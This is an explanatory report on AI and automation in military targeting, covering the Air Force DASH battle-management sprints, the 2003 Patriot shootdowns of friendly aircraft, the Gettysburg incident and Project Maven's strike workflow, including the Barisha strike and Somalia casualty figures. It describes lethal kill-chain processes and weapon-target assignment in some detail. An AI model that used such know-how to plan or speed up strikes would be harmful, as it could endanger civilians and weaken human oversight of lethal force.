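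A language model can read a commander's written orders, a list of targets and a table of weapons, and write a plan with reasons. This is useful because orders often contain conditions that are hard to express in a formula, such as holding fire near a bridge until a convoy has crossed. But the model produces its plan by predicting text, which doesn't ensure that the arithmetic is right or that the plan uses only the missiles in stock. Developers can reduce the risk by having the model translate the orders into numbers and leaving the assignment to an exact method, or by checking the plan with a simulator. ExecutiveGov's *Space Force Weighs 8 AI Projects for Fight Tonight Funding* describes ATWOOD, a tool that a Space Force captain proposed in October 2026. It would combine AI agents with physics-based simulation to recommend weapon-target pairings, and was still competing for funding.

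### Two weeks to write the software

The Air Force calls its experiments DASH, for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. They take place in Las Vegas and usually last two weeks. Programmers from private companies and one team of military programmers write software for air battle managers, the officers and enlisted staff who direct aircraft and weapons from radar screens. The battle managers then use the software in simulated combat. The Air Force divides command and control into 52 decisions, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), and each of the first three sprints covered one of them.

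| Experiment | Task | People alone | Software, or people using it | Usable plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide what actions are possible against an object | No time published | Decisions seven times faster | Three times as many valid answers as people alone |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Choose the weapon for a target | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds | 70% for one tool; errors "on par" with people |
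| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan a whole mission | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 97% for the best tool; 48% for people |
| MASH, May 2026 | All three tasks in sequence | One task in 50 to 60 minutes | Five or six in the same time | No figure |
| DASH, July 2026 | Recommend actions and plan missions | No figure | No figure | No figure |

Most of these figures come from the Air Force, through its officers or through Deb Henley, a public-affairs writer for the wing that hosts the events. In DASH 1, four company teams and the military team worked with American and Canadian battle managers. Henley (2025) explains in *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* that the battle managers completed one scenario with their usual tools, then a similar one with the new software. They therefore had more practice by the time they used the software.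 Practice alone is unlikely to make people seven times faster, but it probably accounts for some of the gain.

DASH 2 came closest to the assignment problem. Six companies and the military team wrote programs that ranked the available weapons for each target. The options included aircraft, Army missile-defence batteries, Navy destroyers and cyber operations. According to the Pentagon's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two of the companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour, or around 300 per problem. A battle manager reading all 6,000 in that hour would have 0.6 seconds for each, so in practice people look at the top of the list, and their choice depends mostly on the ranking rule.

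Estimates of how much faster than humans the software was in DASH 2 range from 16 times to 400 times. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the experiments, told DefenseScoop it was 16 times faster. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated the 400 figure by comparing plans per minute, using numbers Major General Robert Claude gave reporters. That figure includes plans that would not have worked.

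### Infrared missiles in cloud

Some of the DASH 2 plans would not have worked. Claude said they "weren't necessarily completely viable". In his example, reported in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software might pair a target with an infrared-guided weapon on a cloudy day, when the weapon would have trouble detecting it. This error comes from leaving something out, whereas a hallucination in the usual sense is a fact invented by a language model. An exact method would make the same mistake if its inputs did not include the weather.

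Suppose an infrared missile has a 0.7 chance of destroying a target in clear sky and 0.1 in cloud, while a radar-guided missile has a 0.5 chance in either. A program that uses the clear-sky figure picks the infrared missile and predicts that 3 of every 10 targets will survive. In cloud, an average of 9 would survive, compared with 5 if the program had picked the radar-guided missile. The plan looks sensible on the screen, so a tired officer who has not checked the forecast could easily approve it.

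The Pentagon describes the same experiment as a success in which the software was as accurate as people. This doesn't contradict Claude, since people make mistakes too. The Pentagon also says that 70 per cent of one tool's recommendations were valid, and claims that a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 per cent. At 70 per cent, a tool that produced 6,000 options would have produced 1,800 bad ones. Claude blamed the software's errors on the two-week schedule, which left too little time to build in checks, and he expected later versions to do better.

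### The 97 per cent

DASH 3 seems to support him. The task was harder because the software had to write courses of action, which are complete plans that say which units do what, in what order and with what support. A plan to send a bomber, for example, has to include refuelling, surveillance and a way to suppress the enemy's air defences. Six companies and the military team took part, with operators from the United States, Canada and Britain. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took less than a minute and that 97 per cent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, too long to hit the rocket launcher that will be back under the trees in 15, and 48 per cent of their plans met the standard.

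The comparison favours the software in several ways, some of which Ohlund himself listed in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers chose problems outside the operators' normal training, such as protecting a Navy ship that was adrift, and deliberately put the operators under time pressure. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which included each weapon's chance of defeating a given target, and the people forgot some of it. The company with the 97 per cent score had reformatted the spreadsheets and rewritten the narrative parts beforehand so that its program could read them.

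The 97 per cent figure is also for the best of several tools, while the 48 per cent figure seems to be for the human plans as a group. Neither account gives the other tools' scores or the number of plans behind either percentage. A fairer comparison would be between the best tool and the best crew, or between the average tool and the average crew.

According to Breaking Defense, the Air Force evaluated the plans itself. It didn't name the companies, and its accounts don't define "viable" or "tactically valid" or say whether the evaluators knew which plans a machine had written. The Air Force paid for the experiments and wants to buy such tools, so an outside evaluator would have made the result more convincing. The result may still be right, because software that retains every figure in a 20-page briefing probably has an advantage over someone who read it that morning.

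Weather is a bigger gap. Henley reports that the simulation could not fully include it, so the staff added its effects by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. By contrast, *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, an article in SIGNAL Media, the magazine of a US military communications association, calls weather data a key focus of DASH 3. If Henley is right, the experiment tested the plans against airfield closures but perhaps not against cloud over the target, so the 97 per cent figure is poor evidence that the tools had stopped choosing infrared missiles on cloudy days.

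### Three tools in a row

In May 2026 the Air Force linked the three tasks in an experiment called MASH, the "multi" version of DASH. One company's program recommended an action against an object, another's ranked the weapons for it, and a third's built the plan. According to Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, a battle manager, Captain Adam Sochia, said that his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task and could now do five or six in that time. That is about ten minutes per task, by one officer's estimate. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said the data analysis was still under way.

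Errors can build up along such a chain. If each program is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73 per cent of the time. An error at the first step is the most dangerous. If the first program recommends attacking a truck that is really an ambulance, the other two can still choose a suitable weapon and time the escort well, and a person who reviews only the final plan will find nothing wrong with it.

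The July 2026 sprint added scoring software from the Air Force Research Laboratory that showed results to operators and companies in real time. Henley writes in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* that the rules of engagement changed during the scenario while operators were working. This made the test harder and more realistic than the earlier ones, but the account does not report times or the share of plans that were usable.

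It's hard to say which kind of AI produced these results. The Turkish newspaper Ekonomim reports in *Savaş alanında kararları yapay zeka mı verecek?* that the tools included language models, agent-based platforms and machine learning, but the Air Force's accounts don't specify which method produced which score.

### From simulated combat to real combat

The trials are good evidence about speed, because no plausible flaw in the experiment would close the gap between 16 minutes and a few seconds. They are also a safe way to find mistakes, since a bad match in Las Vegas harms no one and programmers sitting behind the operators can fix it the same afternoon. But this arrangement inflates the final scores, because the programmers have spent two weeks tuning their software to the people and the kind of scenario used to test it.

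Simulations are much weaker evidence about how well the plans would work. The DASH 3 briefing gave every kill probability as a fixed figure, but in a war the enemy changes them by moving, jamming, hiding or putting out decoys. The share of plans that are usable doesn't measure their quality either. All three splits of the missiles in the table above would count as usable, though the worst leaves twice as much standing as the best. The Air Force could measure quality by playing out each plan in simulation against officers who act as the enemy, and counting what survives.

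Rare catastrophic errors are even harder to detect. If a tool recommends something catastrophic once in a thousand problems, a trial of 20 problems has a 98 per cent chance of missing it. Generating thousands of solutions to the same 20 problems helps less than it seems to, because a new problem is more likely to expose the fault than another solution to an old one.

DefenseScoop lists risk to civilians among the factors that battle managers consider when they choose a weapon, but the Air Force's accounts don't include how often a plan would have endangered civilians or broken the rules of engagement. They also don't include how often operators caught a bad plan. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part in DASH 3, was sceptical at first and called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions", but she came to trust the system more. Whether that trust was justified depends on whether operators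 noticed the flaws. The organisers could test this by planting bad plans among the good ones.

Ohlund expects the human role to shrink. He told SIGNAL Media that a person in the loop helps create the options, while a person on the loop will "just make some final decisions" after the computer makes and ranks all the recommendations. By the usual definitions both people are in the loop, but the second contributes much less to the plan. Ohlund also said that the Air Force might want to limit the machine's role in some decisions for ethical reasons, and that its experiments had only begun to explore the subject.

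Major General Luke Cropsey, who ran the Air Force's purchases of command-and-control systems, argued for keeping AI to narrow tasks at first. He thought experienced staff would then still have a good sense of what the answer should look like and could check it, Air & Space Forces Magazine reports in *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. In DASH, however, the software's advantage was largest on problems that combined space, cyber and naval forces, which the operators knew least about. One operator, Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, told DefenseScoop that he lacked the training to make full use of other services' weapons, so he wanted software to suggest them. The same lack of training would make him a poor judge of the suggestions. The Air Force could have a specialist from the service that owns the weapon check such plans, but that would use up some of the minutes the software had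 saved.

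## Patriot in 2003: automated air defence under human supervision

Air defence rarely leaves minutes for a specialist's check. Iraqi missiles in 2003 flew at up to three times the speed of sound, according to *Blue On Blue* by the Texas television reporter Riggs (2004). At that speed, roughly a kilometre a second, a missile first detected 60 kilometres away would land in about a minute, and the crew had to launch an interceptor well before then. This is the main reason armed forces have long accepted air-defence weapons that can choose a target and fire at it. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, Aegis and Patriot have been able to do so for decades under defined conditions, according to *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

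Automation is also easier to accept against ballistic missiles, because they have no crew. But during the US-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries twice fired at friendly aircraft that they had classified as missiles, killing three aircrew.

### From a radar track to a launch

A Patriot battery has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station, where an officer and an assistant sit at screens. The radar tracks an object, and the software compares its speed, height and path with programmed criteria for each type of target. The software then displays a symbol for the matching type, such as a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on a radar's emissions.

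The software also uses a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). The battery sends a coded radio signal, and equipment on a friendly aircraft replies automatically. An aircraft that doesn't reply may be hostile, or its equipment may be broken.

The crew add information from other sources, such as reports from other units, and apply the rules of engagement. Patriot has two firing modes, which Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars*. In semi-automatic mode, the battery cannot fire until an operator authorises it, so a person is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so a person is on the loop. In both modes, the crew can abort the missile in flight.

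John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. He traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, official guidance was against using the automatic mode. But crews used it against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War because a person could not complete each step of such an engagement in time. Hawley thinks the war left the Army far too confident in the automatic mode.

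### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at about 18,000 feet as it descended towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The pilot and navigator died instantly.

The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when the symbol for an anti-radiation missile appeared, heading straight for them. They sent an IFF signal and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. The British inquiry, which the Ministry of Defence summarised in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

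The inquiry listed several contributory factors. The programmed criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, far more than the Iraqi threat required, and a Tornado descending to land fitted them. The aircraft's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no cockpit warning. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but the battery had not loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider airspace. Their instructors had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

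A person approved this launch, but nearly everything they knew about the target came from the software that had made the mistake. US Central Command found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

### The F-16 that fired back

On 24 March a Patriot radar about 30 miles south of Najaf locked on to a US Air Force F-16. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar, as Fox News reported in *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*. Nobody was hurt, because the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery, an American official said in Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003). Misidentification could have killed either the pilot or the battery's crew, since the pilot took the radar for an enemy's and the battery, by one newspaper's account, was preparing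 to fire on the F-16.

The crew's role is uncertain. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the soldiers had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the battery on automatic, but gives no source. In a press account reproduced in the AI Incident Database, Riggs, who was there with his camera team, recalled that everyone thought the explosion was a mortar attack. The mortar story may therefore have begun with confusion after the F-16's missile landed. None of these accounts gives the time the pilot or the crew had to decide.

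### The F/A-18

Navy pilots heard about the Tornado too. Lieutenant Nathan White, 30, wrote to his mother about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries". Shortly after midnight on 2 April, he was flying one of two F/A-18s back from a raid near Karbala to their aircraft carrier.

*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) describes US Central Command's findings. One Patriot battery classified White's aircraft as an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command centre, which also marked it as a missile. Seconds later another battery, nearer the front, reported a missile heading for its position. These reports made operators at both batteries and the command centre more confident that the missile was real. The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles, which killed White.

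Hawley describes the order differently. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before a launch, but the batteries stayed in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. The officer directing the battle at the command centre ordered the launchers brought to ready, intending only to prepare them. In automatic mode, however, a ready launcher fires at once, and the officer either did not know that the batteries were in that mode or had forgotten. Riggs, citing unnamed Army sources, also reports an order to ready the launchers followed by an automatic launch.

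If Central Command is right, a person chose to fire because of false information, but if Hawley is right, nobody chose to fire at that moment, and a precaution meant to give people more control helped cause the launch. Riggs found that none of the battalion's data recorders were working, so we may never know which account is right.

The agreement between the batteries was also weaker evidence than it seemed. If two radars each report a false missile once in 100 cases, and their errors are independent, both will do so in the same case only once in 10,000. But if interference or a shared software fault affects both at once, the second report adds almost no evidence. Hawley attributes the original track to electromagnetic interference between radars. On his account, there was no missile, and the interceptor detected White's aircraft when it switched on its seeker near the supposed target.

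Riggs reports that the soldiers could have checked the object's speed by pressing a tab on the screen, but the interceptors launched before anyone did. About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen showed the second F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The battery's officers had orders to fire, but they had more time and held back while they examined the flight data. The next day, soldiers in the battery that had shot down White saw 15 supposed missiles at once, lost contact with headquarters and fired at none of them. These details also come from unnamed sources. If the sources are right, soldiers could overrule the software when they had time to check it or had already learned to distrust it.

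### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a "substantial success". The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were protecting, and none of the nine caused damage or deaths. *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, in Arms Control Today, cites a military spokesperson who said the batteries left another six Iraqi missiles alone because of where the missiles were likely to land. This saved interceptors for missiles that threatened defended areas, and it required the software to predict impact points quickly.

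The panel was much more critical of the shootdowns. The encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises. Air-defence systems shared so little data that a battery could be "very much alone". The operating procedures were largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. The panel thought this design suited a heavy missile attack, but coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the war.

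Patriot wrongly engaged two friendly aircraft in 41,000 flights, or only about one in 20,000. But there were just nine real missiles to engage, so friendly aircraft accounted for two of the 11 engagements, or 18 per cent. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles at the defended areas and the number of mistakes had stayed the same, friendly aircraft would have accounted for 0.2 per cent. Even with the same error rate per flight, the software's missile identifications are much less reliable when real attacks are rare. A crew cannot know how far to trust a missile symbol unless somebody tells them how many friendly aircraft are flying.

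### Supervising a machine that is usually right

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked how crews could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's answer is that people are very poor at this job. A soldier who has watched a system work correctly for weeks becomes less alert and stops checking it. Because the software performs most of the tasks, the soldier also gets less practice and needs longer to understand a situation when it goes wrong. The emergencies that require a person to step in are the hardest to rehearse in a simulator.

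More automation can therefore require more training, because an operator has to know how the software reaches its classifications to recognise a bad one. But after 1991 the Army gave crews less training and assigned less experienced soldiers. American rules for automated air defence required "positive human control", but Hawley says that in practice this could mean little more than having a person in the seat. In his view, a system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

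This is one specialist's account, and he gives no figures for how often crews catch errors. Riggs reports that hundreds of false missile tracks appeared during the war, so crews probably dismissed many of them before and after the two fatal mistakes. However, Hawley had described these problems before the war, in an unpublished 1992 paper, and a member of the Army's investigating team later told him that it had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot".

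### What the armed forces changed

After White's death, the US Air Force, which controls Patriot operations, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The order protected pilots, but a ballistic missile could land before permission came. Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war and that the coalition was lucky Iraq had no more ballistic missiles to fire. In 2017 he wrote that the Air Force still held the authority for every Patriot launch.

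The Army added checks to the kill chain, built scenarios like the 2003 incidents into its courses and taught trainees to question the software's classifications. According to Hawley, the Army did not lengthen the training by much, and it still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became proficient. In later tests of new Patriot software, crews made similar mistakes when events departed from the script.

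British commanders asked for a cockpit warning whenever a Tornado's IFF equipment failed, and for a check of every aircraft's IFF after take-off. The Defense Science Board called for safe corridors for returning aircraft and more control for operators. Safe corridors and working IFF help even when a Patriot crew is tired, because fewer friendly aircraft appear on the crew's screens as missiles.

### Lives saved and lives lost

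Patriot stopped nine missiles and killed three friendly aircrew. It seems likely that the batteries saved more lives than they took. Army commanders said that the first interception had protected a camp of 4,000 soldiers, although the missile might have missed the camp. This is a strong argument for having Patriot, but it doesn't show that the Army had to run it as it did. With narrower criteria and a working IFF set on the Tornado, the batteries could still have hit all nine missiles.

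Supporters of automated air defence often argue that it is acceptable because it is used only for defence, in a small area, against missiles. Proposals for a treaty on autonomous weapons sometimes exempt such systems. In 2003 Patriot had no general role against aircraft, but the limit to missiles failed because the software that applied it also determined which targets counted as missiles. A limit on place or time is more reliable, since a person can enforce it without trusting the software's classification. An automatic mode would have been much less dangerous in airspace that commanders had closed to friendly aircraft.

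Critics can point out that human supervision prevented neither launch. But Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation against a mass ballistic missile attack, which could overwhelm operators approving each shot. He objects to using it by default, with crews who believe the software is always right.

### Recent air defence

Current US systems have automatic modes for the fastest threats, but armed forces seldom publish which mode a crew used in a particular fight. Accidents offer some evidence of how crews and software share the work. In December 2024 the US cruiser Gettysburg, an Aegis ship, fired two missiles at two American F/A-18s over the Red Sea within about a minute. One jet was hit, and its crew ejected safely. The ship's crew also targeted a third aircraft but did not fire. The Navy's inquiry found that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him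 regain it, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

The crew had mistaken the jets for incoming missiles, much as the Patriot crews had. Mishra (2025) reports in *US Navy releases reports on operational mishaps involving USS Truman* that the inquiry also blamed a lack of joint training with the carrier group and the failure of others on the ship to forcefully challenge a bad decision. RecentlyHeard's *Navy Warship Fired On US Fighter Jets Mistaken For Enemy Missiles*, which reposts a Business Insider report, adds that the system for sharing data with other ships had been working badly. People decided to fire, so requiring human approval for every launch would not have prevented the incident.

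In March 2026, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss of three American fighters to "Kuwaiti air defenses", a phrase that could suggest a Patriot error. But Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cited people familiar with the matter, who said suspicion had fallen on at least one Kuwaiti fighter aircraft. If a fighter was responsible, the incident is weak evidence about automated batteries.

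Americans for Responsible Innovation want the Pentagon to certify such systems before it signs a contract because, they argue, the conditions for meaningful oversight are "largely fixed" once forces use a system. Patriot's history partly supports this argument. The Air Force was able to change who had permission to fire while the war was under way, but Hawley found that developers usually tested how crews and software worked together only when a system was nearly finished and little time or money was left to redesign it.

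## Maven: AI-supported targeting from Syria to the 2026 Iran war

Project Maven gave troops unfinished software within months of starting. In April 2017 the US deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, set up a small team under a Marine colonel, Drew Cukor, to bring machine learning into military operations. By December the team's first programs were running in Iraq, Syria and Somalia, according to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which cites a book by the journalist Katrina Manson. *Maven's dawn* is an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths from military strikes.

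### From labelled video to a permanent programme

The programs were first used to review drone video. In Iraq and Afghanistan the armed forces had more cameras in the air than analysts to watch the footage, and some of it was never watched, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) paper *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Satellites add far more imagery. In 2022 the chief technology officer of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's images.

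To teach a program to find trucks, people first mark the trucks in many pictures by hand. The program then makes its own guesses and adjusts itself until they mostly match the marks. Workers had labelled 150,000 images by December 2017, according to the encyclopaedia article *Project Maven*. A program trained this way does best on pictures like the ones it learned from. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) cites Manson's report that the first models' accuracy was below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 per cent. Such a figure could mean that the program missed most of the trucks, or that it marked many rocks as trucks, which is more dangerous if nobody checks.

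Google supplied some of the early technology but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir then built the Maven Smart System, and the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did much to shape it in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes a 90-day cycle in which soldiers tried each new version and programmers then changed it. When soldiers noticed that changing weather was making an algorithm less accurate, for example, they worked with the developers to improve it. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project at the corps, judged it by how efficient targeting became. This standard left the programmers free to change direction, but a project judged on efficiency can succeed without anyone measuring whether it endangers fewer civilians.

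On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the Pentagon to make the Maven Smart System a "program of record", a permanent programme with its own line in the budget, by 30 September. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial images, had already been running Maven as a program of record since 2023, according to Breaking Defense (2024). The agency's part included the models that detect objects in images, while the 2026 order covers Palantir's platform, where staff see the detections and act on them. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every American regional command was already using the platform when Feinberg gave the order.

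### From a detection to a strike

Maven's first step is to combine data. In the earlier example, a drone films the rocket launcher, a satellite records a radar image of the same field, and a listening post picks up a radio message nearby. Maven shows all three on one map. In 2024, the version used by US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 sources. Cukor said that before such software, analysts spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it.

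Combining data can also create false confidence. If the radio message came from a different truck, the map may still show one launcher that three sources seem to confirm. Similarly, the reports from two Patriot batteries seemed to confirm each other in 2003.

Next, programs look for objects in the images. They draw yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. An analyst reviews these labels. Detection needs a lot of computing power, which is scarce. In 2024 the NGA's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said that detections had grown enormously while computing power had stayed at its 2017 level, and that the system was starting to slow down. If the computers cannot process every video, somebody has to decide which areas to search first.

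An analyst then nominates the launcher as a target by selecting it on the screen. In the Scarlet Dragon exercises, staff remove targets that would be unlawful to attack and rank the rest. A program suggests which weapon to use. According to CSIS, the Pentagon's public demonstrations compare the options by measures such as time to strike, distance and fuel. CSIS does not mention expected harm to civilians as a measure, but its list may be incomplete.

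The platform passes the request up the chain of command. Once someone with the authority approves it, a user can order the strike from the same screen and watch the result through the sensors. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to need eight or nine systems, with people moving each detection from one to the next by hand. A single system should remove some copying errors, but it also gives people fewer chances to notice something odd about a target's coordinates.

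Since 2024 Palantir has also connected language models to its military software. Staff can ask them questions in plain English, have them look for patterns in thousands of detections, or request possible courses of action. An anonymous NGA official told Manson that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. CSIS repeats the claim without explaining how it was measured. These features have run on Claude, made by Anthropic, which has since fallen out with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use.

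### Where the official figures come from

In September 2026 James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defence, said that more than 100,000 people were using Maven, up from about 50,000 in January. He linked the growth to the war in Iran, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). Some users work on supply, like the Air Force teams that built airlift tools on the platform, so the figure doesn't show how many people choose or approve targets.

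Stanley has said more than once that Maven helped the United States strike 13,000 targets in the 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the air campaign against Iran, or about 342 a day. CSIS says that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before Maven, but it gives no earlier figure for comparison. Stanley's number includes every target struck with some help from Maven. Staff may have used the platform to find a target, to choose a weapon for one that planners had listed before the war, or just to show a target on a map. The figure doesn't separate these uses, so it cannot show how many targets AI found.

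Stanley himself asked in September whether the armed forces had the supply chains to sustain such a campaign for months or years. He said the Pentagon was now good at the tactical uses of AI but not at connecting its supply data.

The claim that 20 people at the XVIII Airborne Corps did the work of 2,000 comes from Probasco, whose research team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and attended a development exercise in June 2023. The 20 matched the larger cell's performance in exercises, where some units fired live rounds but only at practice targets, whereas the larger cell was fighting a war against an enemy who could hide and shoot back. Probasco does not say how performance was measured, and considers the system's details unsuitable for publication while the military is using it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's later study dates the result to 2022, while CSIS links it to exercises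 in 2023 and 2024.

The number 20 also leaves out people elsewhere who made the work possible, including those at the NGA, which builds many of the detection models, and at the 21 or more companies that helped to develop the system. Even if the claim is considerably exaggerated, a cell a tenth the size of the old one would need far fewer people, which would matter to an army that is short of analysts.

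The figure of 1,000 an hour began as a goal. In August 2024, Probasco wrote that Army leaders hoped Maven would help firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. An Army Times headline that month, *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, referred to targets instead of decisions. In May 2025, Whitworth described the goal in almost the same words as Probasco and called it a "new vision", Breaking Defense reported. By March 2026, he was saying that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware, which cites The Register.

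DASH 2 showed that software can easily produce that many recommendations, but that doesn't mean people can judge 1,000 targets properly in an hour. Neither Probasco nor Whitworth reported a trial in which they did.

If 20 people handled 1,000 recommendations an hour, each person would have 72 seconds per recommendation, like the hurried officer in the earlier example. This is only an illustration, because the two figures come from separate claims and neither source describes a cell of 20 working at that speed. The time would also vary from case to case. If 900 of the 1,000 were obvious mistakes that took 20 seconds each to dismiss, the cell would have nine minutes of one person's time for each of the other 100. If a lawyer, an analyst and a commander all had to look at each of those, they would have three minutes apiece.

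The Iran figures suggest a slower pace than that. Even on the first day, American forces struck about 42 targets an hour across the whole country, and many staffs shared the work. But the average doesn't show how quickly staffs handle urgent cases, since a staff may spend days on a fixed missile factory and only two minutes on a moving car.

### A car in Barisha

On an October night in 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, in the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer called Barakat was riding home with two friends after a day's work at an olive press. Most of the American sensors were pointing at the compound. Maven's software detected their vehicle, which the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Helicopters fired on the vehicle, killing Barakat's friends, Khaled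 Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

This is Shabibi's account, which combines Manson's book with what Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

If the account is right, the software worked as designed. It detected a real vehicle on the road, and if that vehicle had been carrying fighters towards the raid, the detection might have saved American lives. The harm came from the judgement that followed, when somebody had to decide in a hurry who was inside. A model that labels vehicles cannot identify the people inside them, so more accurate vehicle detection would not have helped the three men.

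Better detection can therefore present commanders with more civilians as possible targets. Before Maven, the car might have gone unnoticed. With it, the commander had to make another decision in the middle of a raid, with little time to watch where the car was going. A person gave the order, so the case fits the Pentagon's account of how it uses AI. It is much harder to tell whether the commander had time for feasible precautions, because the military has not published what he saw or how long he had.

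One case doesn't show how often this happens. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI, and Maven's role in this strike became public seven years later.

### Somalia before and after Maven

In an investigation that The Intercept also published, Shabibi tries to work around the secrecy by comparing strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Airwars keeps a record of alleged American strikes there since 2007. The figures below cover the two years before and the two years after Maven's arrival. They come from Bot Mutiny's summary of the Intercept article, except the deaths per strike, which are calculated from the first two rows.

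| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Share of strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Airwars builds its record from local media, social media, photographs and military statements, and it took over earlier data from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism. Its totals are far higher than the military's. In 2020 it estimated that American actions in Somalia had killed between 71 and 139 civilians since 2007, while US Africa Command acknowledged two, according to The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020). Local sources can be wrong or partisan, but a count based only on military figures would miss almost all the deaths those sources report.

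The count also depends on which strikes are included. The two periods together give at least 104 deaths in four years, yet Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of 91 for nearly 19 years of strikes that American forces declared or probably carried out. The difference is probably because the investigation counts alleged strikes, including some with weaker evidence that the United States was responsible. If those were more common in one period than in the other, they would distort the comparison.

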